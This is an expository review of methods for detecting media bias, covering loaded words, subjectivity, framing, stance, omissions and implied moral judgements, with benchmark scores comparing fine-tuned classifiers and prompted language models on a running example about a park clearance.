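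Fine-tuned classifiers may also rely on single words more than their design suggests. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's output, on two models trained to find biased news sentences. The top words included "boasted", "bloated", "dubious" and "antisemitic" for one model, and "heartlessness" and "flippantly" for the other. Most of these words are good clues to bias, but "antisemitic" may be the most accurate description of an attack on a synagogue, and a classifier that gives the word heavy weight risks flagging an accurate report.

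Journalists already use such tools. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The tool highlights subjective sentences in an article and shows their share on a gauge from "objective" to "highly subjective". Its classifier for subjective sentences has an F1 of 0.78 for English. A second classifier in the same tool looks for 23 persuasion techniques, but its macro F1 is only 0.24 across nine languages, so its highlights are much less reliable.

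### One sentence, five methods

Large language models can find loaded words and opinionated sentences without labelled training data. A user writes a prompt describing what to look for, perhaps with a few examples, and the model returns a label or a list of phrases. The table below compares the methods on an invented sentence: "The mayor claimed the camp was dangerous, police tore down 60 tents, and the city managed to offer only 35 beds." The entries are based on how each method works, and a particular program could give different results.

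| Method | Likely to flag | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "dangerous" | That the opinion is the mayor's; "tore down" |
| 2013 Wikipedia method | One word, perhaps "claimed" | Every other problem in the sentence |
| Connotation frames | "tore down", as harm done by the police | "only" |
| Fine-tuned sentence classifier | The whole sentence | Which words are responsible |
| Prompted language model | "claimed", "tore down", "managed to" and "only", if the prompt asks for all such wording | Whatever the prompt's definition leaves out |

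### The CheckThat! 2025 competition

CheckThat!, an annual competition on tasks related to fact-checking, showed how much the definition matters. In 2025, one task was to label sentences from news articles in several languages as subjective or objective, and the organisers ranked teams by macro F1. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with prompted models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

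Their published scores for English are consistent with a set of 484 sentences, of which annotators labelled 122 subjective and 362 objective. The last two columns give approximate counts calculated from those scores.

| System | Macro F1 | Subjective sentences found (of 122) | False alarms (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.70 | 48 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.54 | 82 | 174 |
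| GPT-4o-mini, annotation guidelines | 0.66 | 68 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guidelines and six examples | 0.76 | 73 | 33 |
| Vote of five models | 0.79 | 72 | 22 |

RoBERTa was usually right when it flagged a sentence as subjective, but it found only 39% of the subjective sentences. GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt flagged too many sentences. That prompt only told the model that it was a linguistic expert and asked for one of the two labels. Of the sentences it called subjective, only 32% were subjective according to the annotators, compared with 25% if it had flagged all 484 sentences.

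Adding the annotation guidelines removed more than half of the false alarms, but the model also found 14 fewer subjective sentences. The guidelines therefore helped mainly by specifying what not to count as subjective. Some of their rules are hard to guess. A sentence containing only reported speech is always objective, because the task concerns the article's author, not the person quoted. A statement of emotion can count as objective if nobody could check it or put it more neutrally. Speculation and intensifiers, such as the "so" in "so damaged", suggest subjectivity.

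Someone who had never seen these rules might well call "the senator said the law was a disgrace" subjective. The competition would mark that as an error, though the answer is sensible under a slightly different definition of subjectivity. So the score of 0.54 mostly shows that GPT-4o-mini's default definition differed from the organisers', and it is weak evidence of whether the model could recognise opinions.

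Adding six labelled examples then cut the false alarms from 80 to 33, which suggests that even the written guidelines left out much of what annotators did. More elaborate methods added little. In one, two models argued for opposite labels and a third decided, which gave a macro F1 of 0.77. The vote of five models did best but still missed 41% of the subjective sentences. The data contained only 122 subjective sentences, so I would not read much into differences of a point or two.

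In the official English test, the CEA-List team came third with 0.774. The winner scored 0.805 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.537. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, won the Italian test with 0.810 by giving OpenAI's o3-mini 14 annotation rules and no labelled examples. The best scores in the other languages ranged from 0.852 in German to 0.507 in Greek, where the teams had no training data.

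### Newer models and exact phrases

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the best more recent comparison concerns a related task. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) asked models whether English news sentences contained any of 23 propaganda techniques, including loaded language. Annotators had found at least one technique in 28% of these sentences.

| System | Macro F1, English |
|---|---|
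| Coin toss | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.735 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, slightly outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even before fine-tuning, though this probably doesn't mean it understands persuasion better. All the prompted models received definitions of the labels, but only fine-tuning gave a model thousands of examples of how these annotators had applied them. For tasks like this one, models seem to lack knowledge of the annotators' habits more than general ability. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better, though greater ability alone would not give them knowledge of how a given team of annotators applied the labels.

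Marking the exact phrase is generally harder than labelling the sentence. The best fine-tuned system that Kmainasi and colleagues tested scored 0.255 in English at finding each propagandistic phrase and naming its technique. That is a low score, though it isn't directly comparable with macro F1 because it gives partial credit for overlap.

Some of the difficulty comes from deciding where a loaded phrase starts and ends. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, find wording that triggers cognitive biases in news readers. It compares each phrase a model marks with the phrases annotators marked. The threshold for a match is an overlap of half the text that the two phrases cover together. Suppose the annotators marked "tore down" and the model marked "police tore down 60 tents". The overlap is 9 characters out of 25, so the model gets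 no credit, although an editor would find its answer useful. A low score on exact phrases can therefore understate how much a tool would help someone who is going to reread the whole sentence anyway.

### When the annotators disagree

Every score in this section measures agreement with people's labels, so it is only as meaningful as those labels. From the counts in the CheckThat! table, GPT-4o-mini given six examples has a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53 with the official labels, which is moderate agreement. Whether that is good depends on how well human annotators agree with each other.

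Human raters often agree poorly. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for several kinds of bias, each on a scale from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for scales and for more than two raters. Among people using the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.17 for linguistic bias, the category that covers loaded words. Confident raters gave more extreme ratings but did not agree with each other any better.

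The experiment was mainly designed to vary the definition of linguistic bias, and each participant received one of three definitions from the research literature. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 for grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 for demeaning labels. Making a definition longer had little effect. The raters' political orientation made at most a tiny difference, which is surprising because people often assume that disagreements about bias are really about politics.

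Wessel and colleagues gave the same definitions to four language models. For linguistic bias, changing the definition moved the models' average ratings by as much as 1.08 to 1.47 points, compared with 0.84 for people. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people partly rely on a general idea of bias they already have, while models follow the supplied wording more literally. This helps a user who has a precise definition but makes a vague request such as "find the biased language" risky. The models showed little sign of uncertainty as their ratings shifted.

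Checking models' ratings against each other is no substitute for checking them against human ratings. Across articles, the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but model ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.26 to 0.51.

Some disagreement comes from labelling errors. In the Arabic part of CheckThat! 2025, Elbouanani and colleagues found a rallying call against "the enemy" labelled objective and an announcement of a World Cup broadcast labelled subjective. Everything they tried had scored below 0.55. When one of them, a native speaker, relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65. This suggests that labelling errors had lowered the scores, but the evidence is weak because the relabeller already suspected the original labels.

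Better annotators would not remove all of the disagreement. Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences on which annotators had conflicted, and found sarcasm ("What could possibly go wrong?"), politically charged labels and phrases such as "bribed by a globalist billionaire". Bribery is a factual allegation that a court could test, while "globalist" is an insult to some readers and a description to others. Giving the whole phrase one of two labels loses what an editor would most want to know, which is that the allegation needs evidence and "globalist" may need rewording.

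### Subjective sentences that judge nobody

Even a perfect subjectivity detector would not single out moral evaluation, because a sentence can be subjective without making a moral judgment. "This dish is very delicious", an example from *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, is subjective but has no moral content. "New York is the greatest state in the northeastern United States", which Li and Zhu use to illustrate framing bias, praises a state without calling anyone's conduct right or wrong. Under the CheckThat! guidelines, a guess about next year's election could also count as subjective.

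Under the same guidelines, some sentences that contain moral judgements also count as objective. "The bishop called the eviction a sin" is one, because it is reported speech. This rule is reasonable for measuring an author's opinions, but it would work poorly for checking whether an article quotes only people who condemn the eviction. The cold-night report of the park clearance would probably pass every test described here.

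## How are framing, emphasis and stance detected?

The slant in the cold-night report comes from the complaints it leaves out. Word lists and sentence classifiers don't detect it because they check only the words that are present, and nothing is wrong with those.

Researchers have built programs that classify whole texts by which aspect of an issue they emphasize or which side they take. To detect that a text has left out a fact, a program also needs another account of the same event.

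### Fifteen general frames

Most frame detection builds on the categories that Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) used in *The Media Frames Corpus*, a collection of US newspaper articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The 15 categories are meant to fit any policy issue. They include economics, morality, fairness and equality, crime and punishment, health and safety, quality of life and public opinion, plus "other" for the rest. The annotators, 19 undergraduates, marked every frame they found in an article, highlighted the passages that signalled it, and chose one primary frame for the article.

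The annotators' agreement on the primary frame, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, never exceeded 0.70. On the highlighted passages it ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. The passage score penalizes mismatches heavily because it squares their length, so a highlight that runs 50 characters too long adds 2,500 to the disagreement. But some of the disagreement was about meaning. A Denver Post editorial opens by granting that critics of illegal immigration have cogent arguments for stricter policies. One annotator labelled the opening as policy prescription and another as public opinion, and both readings are reasonable. Card and colleagues treat such cases as information about how differently people read the same text.

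A frame label doesn't show which side a text favours. An article about the cost of the park clearance could defend or attack the city. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on migration in which the "cultural identity" frame leaned only slightly liberal. When the earlier researchers split it into two narrower frames, diversity as a hero and migration as a threat to national cohesion, the two clearly separated liberals from conservatives. However, the narrower labels are probably useless for articles about tobacco.

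An annotator would probably label the cold-night report "health and safety" and the complaints report "public opinion". Those labels show that the two reports stress different things, but not what either one omitted.

### From trained classifiers to prompted models

SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language technology, included a task on framing in 2023. According to *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), teams had to classify news articles as reporting, opinion or satire, and identify which of 14 frames each article used. They had training data in six languages but none in three others. A third subtask was to identify which of 23 persuasion techniques each paragraph used. Loaded language was the most common technique, at 22%, according to *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* (2023).

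*SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes the combination of fine-tuned models that achieved the best average rank on frames. The organisers ranked teams by micro F1, which pools the decisions on all frames before calculating the score, so common frames count for more than rare ones. Daffara and colleagues point out that the organisers did not report how well their annotators agreed on frames. Without that figure, it is hard to know how high a score was possible.

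Daffara and colleagues also compared fine-tuned classifiers with prompted models on choosing the primary frame, using the US corpus and 300 Brazilian news articles that they had labelled with the same 15 frames. The classifiers were fine-tuned only on the US articles.

| System | Accuracy, US articles | Accuracy, Brazilian articles |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common frame | 21% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 67% | 53% |
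| Multilingual-E5, fine-tuned | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46% | 59% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because an answer on a Brazilian article counted as correct if it matched either of two annotators. The fine-tuned classifiers did better on the US articles, as they had with propaganda techniques, but they lost that advantage on the Brazilian ones.

Some of GPT-4o's errors may come from how the categories are defined. On the US articles, it tended to do worst on the frames that human annotators had also found hardest to agree on, although Daffara and colleagues hadn't trained it on those annotators' labels. They suspect that the definitions are too vague. Background knowledge also affects labelling. One of their two annotators, who was Portuguese, misread "bolsas" in a headline about Brazilian scholarships as the stock exchange and labelled the article economic. On the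 Brazilian news, GPT-4o had the most trouble with "morality" and "capacity and resources". Morality is the frame closest to moral evaluation, but it was rare in that data, so this is weak evidence.

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) read US coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak and drew up seven frames of their own, such as "public health failure", rather than using ready-made categories. On 100 test articles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 matched the reference labels with a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa and 0.28 for a word-counting classifier. Two human coders agreed with each other at 0.57 on their first attempt, so Claude did about as well as people who hadn't yet discussed the task. After discussing their differences, the coders reached 0.84. Human feedback given to a smaller model, Llama 3.1, didn't produce the same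 improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 is from 2025, and its successors may well do better.

Kunjar and colleagues told the coders to look for explicit frames and ignore inferred connotations, so we can learn little from their scores about frames that are only implied.

A prompted model can also name frames freely. In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), this produced more than 56,000 different frames, few of which appeared often. Such labels can fit each article closely, but their counts can't be used to compare two newspapers.

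### Which frame, or framed at all?

A reader who worries about slant usually wants to know whether a text is framed at all. Pastorino and Moosavi's labels for news summaries, described earlier, record this. They count a summary as framed if it presents the event through an identifiable interpretive lens, including by selective emphasis or omission. "The clearance cost the city $90,000" can be classed as having an economic frame, but it may be unframed by their definition. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) grades the intensity of framing in 63,926 Chinese headlines on five levels.

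Whether a text is framed is harder to define. Every text selects what to include, so an annotator who calls one "not framed" needs some idea of what an unframed account would contain. The American raters in the bias-definition experiment had no such account, because they judged each article on its own, without other coverage to check it against. Wessel and colleagues asked them about four kinds of bias, including context bias, which concerns the text as a whole and includes omission. Context bias got the highest average rating of the four, 3.61 out of 6, but agreement among people with the same definition was only 0.18. Readers suspected this kind of bias but could not agree on which articles had it.

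### Stance towards a target

A stance detection program receives a text and a named target, such as a person or a policy, and labels the text as for the target, against it or neither. The usual set-up comes from SemEval-2016 Task 6, a competition on English tweets that Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) describe in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*. The five targets in the main task were atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. A smaller task used 707 tweets about Donald Trump, according to *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017).

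A tweet can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. For example, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is probably against Trump. The label also depends on the wording of the target. "The pregnant are more than walking incubators" counts as in favour when the target is legal abortion, but would count as against if the target were the pro-life movement.

The annotators' instructions differ from those of the CheckThat! competition in how they treat reported opinions, a difference that matters for news. If a tweet only passed on someone else's opinion, annotators gave it that person's stance. They would label "The bishop called the eviction a sin" as against the eviction, while CheckThat! would count it as objective.

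The label "neither" mostly marks tweets whose stance annotators could not determine. Annotators saw positive signs of neutrality in fewer than 1% of tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged those with the tweets that gave no clue about stance. They also excluded the 28% of tweets on which fewer than three in five annotators agreed, which makes the test easier than classifying real tweets. Even so, the winning team scored only 67.8 out of 100 on the average of the F1 scores for "for" and "against", compared with 65.2 for always guessing the most common stance for each target.

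### Harsh but necessary

People easily confuse stance with sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of the language. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. A text can also oppose something in positive language. Most of the training tweets about atheism opposed it, and most were positive in tone, presumably because their writers were praising faith.

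Mohammad and colleagues tested how well tone alone predicts stance. They gave an imaginary program the correct sentiment of every tweet, as labelled by people, and for each target let it use whichever rule worked better, either that positive tweets are for the target or that they are against it. It scored 57.2, worse than the guessing strategy. On a second average that gives all five targets equal weight, it beat guessing by 53.1 to 40.1. Tone is a useful clue to stance, but a program that relies on it alone will often be wrong.

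Stance is also distinct from moral evaluation. Someone can oppose the park clearance because it was expensive, without thinking that anyone acted wrongly.

### When the text only implies a stance

Implicit stance was already harder to detect in 2016. Mohammad and colleagues' classifier scored 75.0 on tweets that gave an opinion of the target itself and 43.0 on tweets that gave an opinion of something else.

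Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, looked at whether language models have the same problem. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each text from 0 to 4 on seven sources of difficulty, including whether it names the target, whether it is mainly about the target, how indirect it is and how much background knowledge it requires. They combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 1:

index = 0.65 × (average rating ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating ÷ 4)

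The second term lets one severe difficulty count heavily, so a text with low scores elsewhere doesn't look easy. Suppose the Jeb Bush tweet gets a 4 for not naming Trump, and 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on the rest. The average is 1.57 out of 4, or 0.39, so the index is 0.65 × 0.39 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.61.

On texts that did express a stance, accuracy fell from 0.755 when the index was below 0.45 to 0.605 in the middle range and 0.323 from 0.70 upwards. The models labelled too many of the easier texts "against" and too many of the hardest ones "neither". Of 87 very indirect tweets that annotators had labelled "against", 68 were labelled "neither". GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o-mini at moderate difficulty, but it labelled hard tweets "neither" even more often.

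Niu and Zhang then tried to fix this with prompting, on 187 of the hardest tweets. A plain prompt got 58.3% right, including tweets for which "neither" was correct. Accuracy was 57.8% with Wikipedia passages added, and 47.1% with either worked examples or a debate between several models. Labelled examples had helped in CheckThat!, but many of these tweets are missing the conversation they were replying to, which an example can't supply.

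"Neither" is sometimes the correct label. In VAST, a second dataset that Niu and Zhang used, it was the reference label for 250 of the 288 texts rated hardest. A language model rated the difficulty. Two other models largely agreed with its ratings, but no people checked them. All the models whose stance labels Niu and Zhang analysed date from 2024 or earlier.

VAST was designed to test unseen targets, meaning topics absent from the training data. Older classifiers tend to do poorly on these, according to *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025). A prompted model needs no training for each target, so a user can just name one. Results still vary widely. For the target "election", every model Niu and Zhang tested had a macro F1 between 26% and 34%, close to chance. The target itself may be part of the reason, because it is unclear what being for or against "election" would mean.

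### Do a model's own leanings affect its labels?

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion that match the 2016 competition's test data. Annotators had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against legal abortion. Mistral and Qwen2.5 each gave that label to 43.9% and Zephyr to 27.9%, and all three overused the neutral label. A researcher who relied on Zephyr would have described tweets that mostly opposed legal abortion as fairly evenly split.

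Kotte calls this neutrality bias, and suggests that training models to give socially acceptable answers makes them soften strong positions. Niu and Zhang's results suggest another explanation. About two thirds of the abortion tweets in the 2016 data never use the words "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice", and models default to "neither" when a stance is indirect, whatever the topic. Kotte's experiment can't separate the two explanations because it covers only one topic. With language about safety and fairness added to the prompt, the share of tweets Mistral counted as opposed fell to 37.1%, as Kotte's explanation would predict, but Qwen's share rose slightly, to 46.1%.

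Neither explanation involves a model favouring one side of the abortion debate. To show such a bias, a study would have to find more errors on one side's tweets than on equally indirect tweets from the other. The choice of labels also matters. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a prompt that allowed only "favor" or "against", so its models had to guess a side when a text was unclear.

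Accurate totals don't rule out such problems. On a separate hate-speech task, Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of tweets were hateful, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

### Finding what a report leaves out

Selective emphasis is the hardest case, since a reader can see an omission only by comparing the text with a source or with a set of known facts. The comparison itself is simple:

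1. List the facts in the source.
2. Mark which of them survive in the report.
3. For each missing fact, work out which side its absence helps.

For the third step, a guide to kinds of bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the rule that missing context favours "the interpretation that the missing context would undermine". The freezing temperature undermines the view that the clearance was routine, so leaving it out helps the city. The table applies the three steps to the two selective park reports, with the plain report as the source.

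| Fact in the source | Cold-night report | Complaints report | Leaving it out helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police removed 60 tents | Kept | Number missing | The city, slightly |
| About 80 people lived there | Kept | Missing | The city |
| The city offered 35 beds | Kept | Kept | Depends on the line above |
| Neighbours filed 140 complaints | Missing | Kept | The city's critics |
| It was below freezing | Kept, moved to the start | Missing | The city |

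The complaints report leaves out only facts that count against the city, while the single fact missing from the cold-night report is in the city's favor. The table also shows two weaknesses of the method. Ticking off facts doesn't capture their order, which is why the temperature needed a note. It also doesn't capture how facts interact, as the number of beds and the number of residents do.

One lopsided report is weak evidence of its writer's bias, because the omissions could be due to chance. Someone who cut three of the five facts at random would remove exactly the three that hurt the city one time in ten, and someone who cut a single fact at random would remove the complaints one time in five. To show that a newspaper or a chatbot favours one side, a critic needs many reports whose omissions mostly favour the same side.

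### Comparing several reports of one event

A summary or headline can be checked against the full article, as *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does with news previews. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion at spotting misleading omissions. Most of the problems were local, such as missing background, and few recast the whole story.

A news report usually has no such source, so researchers compare it with other reports of the same event. *In Plain Sight* (2019) collected three articles on each of 100 events, from outlets with different politics. Its annotators marked loaded wording separately from "informational bias", the paper's term for tangential, speculative or background material that sways readers. *All Things Considered* (2023) looks for a partisan choice of events, and notes that many mainstream outlets avoid openly ideological language and may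 sway readers only through what they select.

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, automated most of the fact-by-fact comparison. Their program pools the sentences from every report of an event and uses a classifier to pick out the important ones. It then checks each report for sentences with similar meanings, and counts the important sentences that have no match as that report's omissions.

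The classifier judged importance well, with an F1 of 0.887. A smaller version scored 0.617 when it saw each sentence alone and 0.870 when it also saw 100 words from a neutral report of the event. Jaradat and colleagues had no human labels for omissions, so they couldn't directly measure how well the program detected them. Instead they ran it on 2,453 events and compared each outlet's average number of omissions with published ratings of its bias. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

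The link may be weak because the program stops before the third step. It counts missing facts without working out whom they would have helped, so a short, even-handed report could look worse than a long, slanted one. Matching by meaning also goes wrong at times, and if the program fails to recognise a reworded fact, it will record an omission that never happened. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes using plagiarism-detection methods for this matching.

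*Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) uses a simpler test, in which a report has an omission if other reports cover a person or group with a stake in the event and it doesn't. The test would flag both park reports, since one never mentions the neighbours and the other never mentions the residents, but it would not flag the missing temperature.

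Omission is not always a sign of slant. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort omissions in samples of English and Chinese news. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and stakeholders, while genuine news more often left out complexity, which any short account has to do.

Comparing reports also can't reveal a fact that every outlet missed. *NewsLens* (2026) tries to address this by having language models list what neither a progressive nor a conservative framing of a story covers. For a set of articles about Kashmir, the list included independent checks of the casualty figures. Such checks are sensible to want, but no source contains them, so the list depends on the model's own view of what a full account would include. In the park example, a model might list whether anyone accepted a bed as missing information, but a reporter would have to find the answer.

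## Can models recognise a moral judgement that is only implied?

The sentence "the city managed to offer only 35 beds" implies criticism through its wording rather than by leaving something out. To detect that criticism, a program has to work out what the sentence takes for granted or leads readers to conclude.

The table shows four ways to convey a verdict without stating it, using invented sentences about the park clearance.

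| Method | Example | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "The city failed to open a second shelter." | The city should have opened one |
| Implicature | "The city offered only 35 beds." | The city did too little |
| Naming a victim and a culprit | "Contractors threw away a pensioner's heart pills." | The contractors acted wrongly |
| Appeal to a value | "A decent city protects people from the cold." | This city should have done so |

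"Failed to" implies that somebody expected a second shelter, but that expectation needn't be moral, since "the rocket failed to launch" doesn't imply blame. "Only" doesn't always signal criticism either, because "only 35 people fell ill" is good news. The sentence about the pills contains no evaluative word, and it implies criticism only if readers think that throwing away someone's medicine is wrong. The last sentence states a general value, which readers have to apply to the clearance themselves. So a program can't find implied judgements just by searching for certain words. It also needs information about what people expect of cities and contractors.

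### Inferring what a speaker means

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested how well models recognise implied statements in general, not moral judgements specifically. They used 271 short texts, each paired with a statement that the text implies. On dialogues written for research, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, accepted the implied statement 81% of the time and people did so 91% of the time. On real conversations, the best model accepted it 60% of the time and people 78%. The human figures come from averaging about five people's ratings of each item, so a single reader would probably do worse.

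Models matched people on sentences where "some" implies "not all". But two of the models got a perfect score even when the prompt left out the sentence, so this result is poor evidence that they understood the sentences.

The researchers also tested what happens when speakers take back something they implied. In 40% of cases from the real conversations, the best model both recognised the implied statement and became less confident in it after the speaker took it back, compared with 72% for people. A model with this weakness might still treat "only 35 beds" as criticism after the reporter explained that the county had no others free.

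### What counts as moralising

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies appeals to values in German texts. It counts a passage as moralising if the passage invokes a moral value to justify a demand. The demand can be to do something, to refrain from doing it or to adopt a stance, and it can be implicit. For example, one text notes that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality. The value is equality, and the annotators wrote out the implicit demand as "Women should be paid equally".

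Moral vocabulary alone isn't enough to show that a passage is moralising. The term "child poverty" can appear in a moralising attack on a mayor for ignoring it while funding prestige projects, but also in a factual account of researchers collecting data on it.

In each moralising passage, annotators marked the demand, the protagonists (the people and groups involved), and the phrases that express values. They also recorded whether each protagonist makes the demand, is its target, or would gain or lose from it.

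Becker and colleagues found the corpus's 11,503 passages by searching for about 3,000 words that often indicate morality. The passages come from parliamentary debates, interviews, newspaper commentaries, letters to the editor, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. About 21% are moralising, ranging from 36% in parliamentary debates to 5.5% in non-fiction. Annotators found the demand explicit in 53% of cases and implicit in 47%, so the corpus can be used to test whether models recognise both stated and unstated judgements.

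Two annotators with a background in linguistics labelled each passage as moralising or not, with a kappa of 0.71. Experts later rechecked the test passages labelled neutral and found another 278 moralising ones, more than a third of the final total in the test data. The annotators had agreed well but had often missed the same cases.

### Five models and seven prompts

Becker and colleagues tested five models with seven prompts. One prompt gave minimal instructions. Four gave a detailed definition to apply step by step, with or without ten examples and with or without a request to explain the reasoning. The last two followed the annotation manual, one of them with a request for an explanation.

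The error rates in the table are approximations derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall. "False alarms" is the share of neutral passages that a model labelled moralising, and "missed" is the share of moralising passages it labelled neutral.

| Model | Macro F1, minimal prompt | Macro F1, best prompt | False alarms, minimal prompt | False alarms, best prompt | Missed, best prompt |
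|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A | 0.55 | 0.78 | 64% | 20% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 | 51% | 11% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 55% | 23% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 | 88% | 39% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 68% | 39% | 12% |

With the minimal prompt, every model flagged more than half of the neutral passages and missed very few moralising ones. The detailed definitions helped mostly by specifying what not to count, as the annotation guidelines had in the CheckThat! competition. Adding examples or asking for explanations did not consistently improve the results, and a majority vote of all five models did no better than Command A alone.

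### Are implicit demands the main problem?

Five people labelled 150 passages. The two students on the project labelled 23–24% of them as moralising, the three experts labelled an average of 38%, and the models averaged 59%. Becker and colleagues suggest that the experts marked more than the students because the project's definition is broader than the everyday one.

Measured against the majority human label, the models made 85 misses and 729 false alarms across all prompts. In 51 of the misses, the model hadn't recognised the demand, and 43 of those demands were implicit. Many of these passages described a bad situation without calling for change. Implicit demands explain about half of the misses, but only about 5% of all the errors.

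Models also did well at putting demands into words. Annotators rated 1,095 demands that models had extracted or written for passages known to be moralising, and the average accuracy rating was 4.27 out of 5. Implicit demands scored about as well as explicit ones. The models were much worse at marking the exact phrases that express values, with F1 scores of at most 0.22. So when a passage does contain an implicit demand, models can usually describe it accurately, but they often label passages as moralising when people don't.

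Becker and colleagues attribute the false alarms to neutral uses of words such as "duty" and "responsibility", to missing context and to borderline passages. If the models are relying on moral vocabulary, that would fit an finding from another study. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found that supposedly moral features inside small open models respond mostly to the word "morally".

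Some of these false alarms are errors only under the project's definition. One example of neutral vocabulary is a history passage that accuses politicians of "breathtaking recklessness" in starting the world wars. It makes no demand, so it isn't moralising in the project's sense, but it clearly isn't purely descriptive either. Another case is a letter that argues most accused people need an oral hearing and calls the reading of the indictment "an undignified ritual". Of the 35 combinations of model and prompt, 33 labelled the letter as moralising, while four of the five people disagreed. The moralising label is arguably more defensible, since the letter appeals to dignity and demands hearings.

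### Moral foundations as labels

Most research on detecting moral content uses labels from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. According to the theory, moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns, usually listed as care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Psychologists dispute the theory, but researchers can use its categories without accepting its account of the mind, as Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) explicitly do in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*.

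A moral foundation label records which moral concern a text expresses, openly or not. "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" gets the label "care". The sentence states no judgement, though many readers will infer one about border policy.

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared prompted models with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table shows how often each system was wrong about whether a Reddit comment expressed any moral foundation. The second prompt included instructions meant to make models find more moral content.

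| System | Missed, simple prompt | False alarms, simple prompt | Missed, second prompt | False alarms, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 37% | 7% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 37% | 2% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18% | 47% | 10% | 62% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 20% | 10% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 24% | 31% | 34% |

DeBERTa, which needs no prompt, missed about 22% of moral comments and wrongly flagged about 22% of the others as moral. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 63%. Its figures apply only to the second prompt, which reduced its misses but increased its false alarms by more.

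With the second prompt, the Reddit results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini are identical to three decimal places on every measure and for every foundation, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. DeBERTa's figures also conflict, since its listed recall of 0.862 would mean that it missed 14% of moral comments, not 22%. The two figures probably come from different confidence thresholds for flagging a comment.

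DeBERTa also had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection of Reddit comments. A version trained on tweets instead missed 31% of the comments with moral content and flagged 25% of those without it, about the same average error as Claude Sonnet 4 with the simple prompt. The gap in deciding whether a comment has any moral content may therefore be mostly due to training on similar texts with similar labels.

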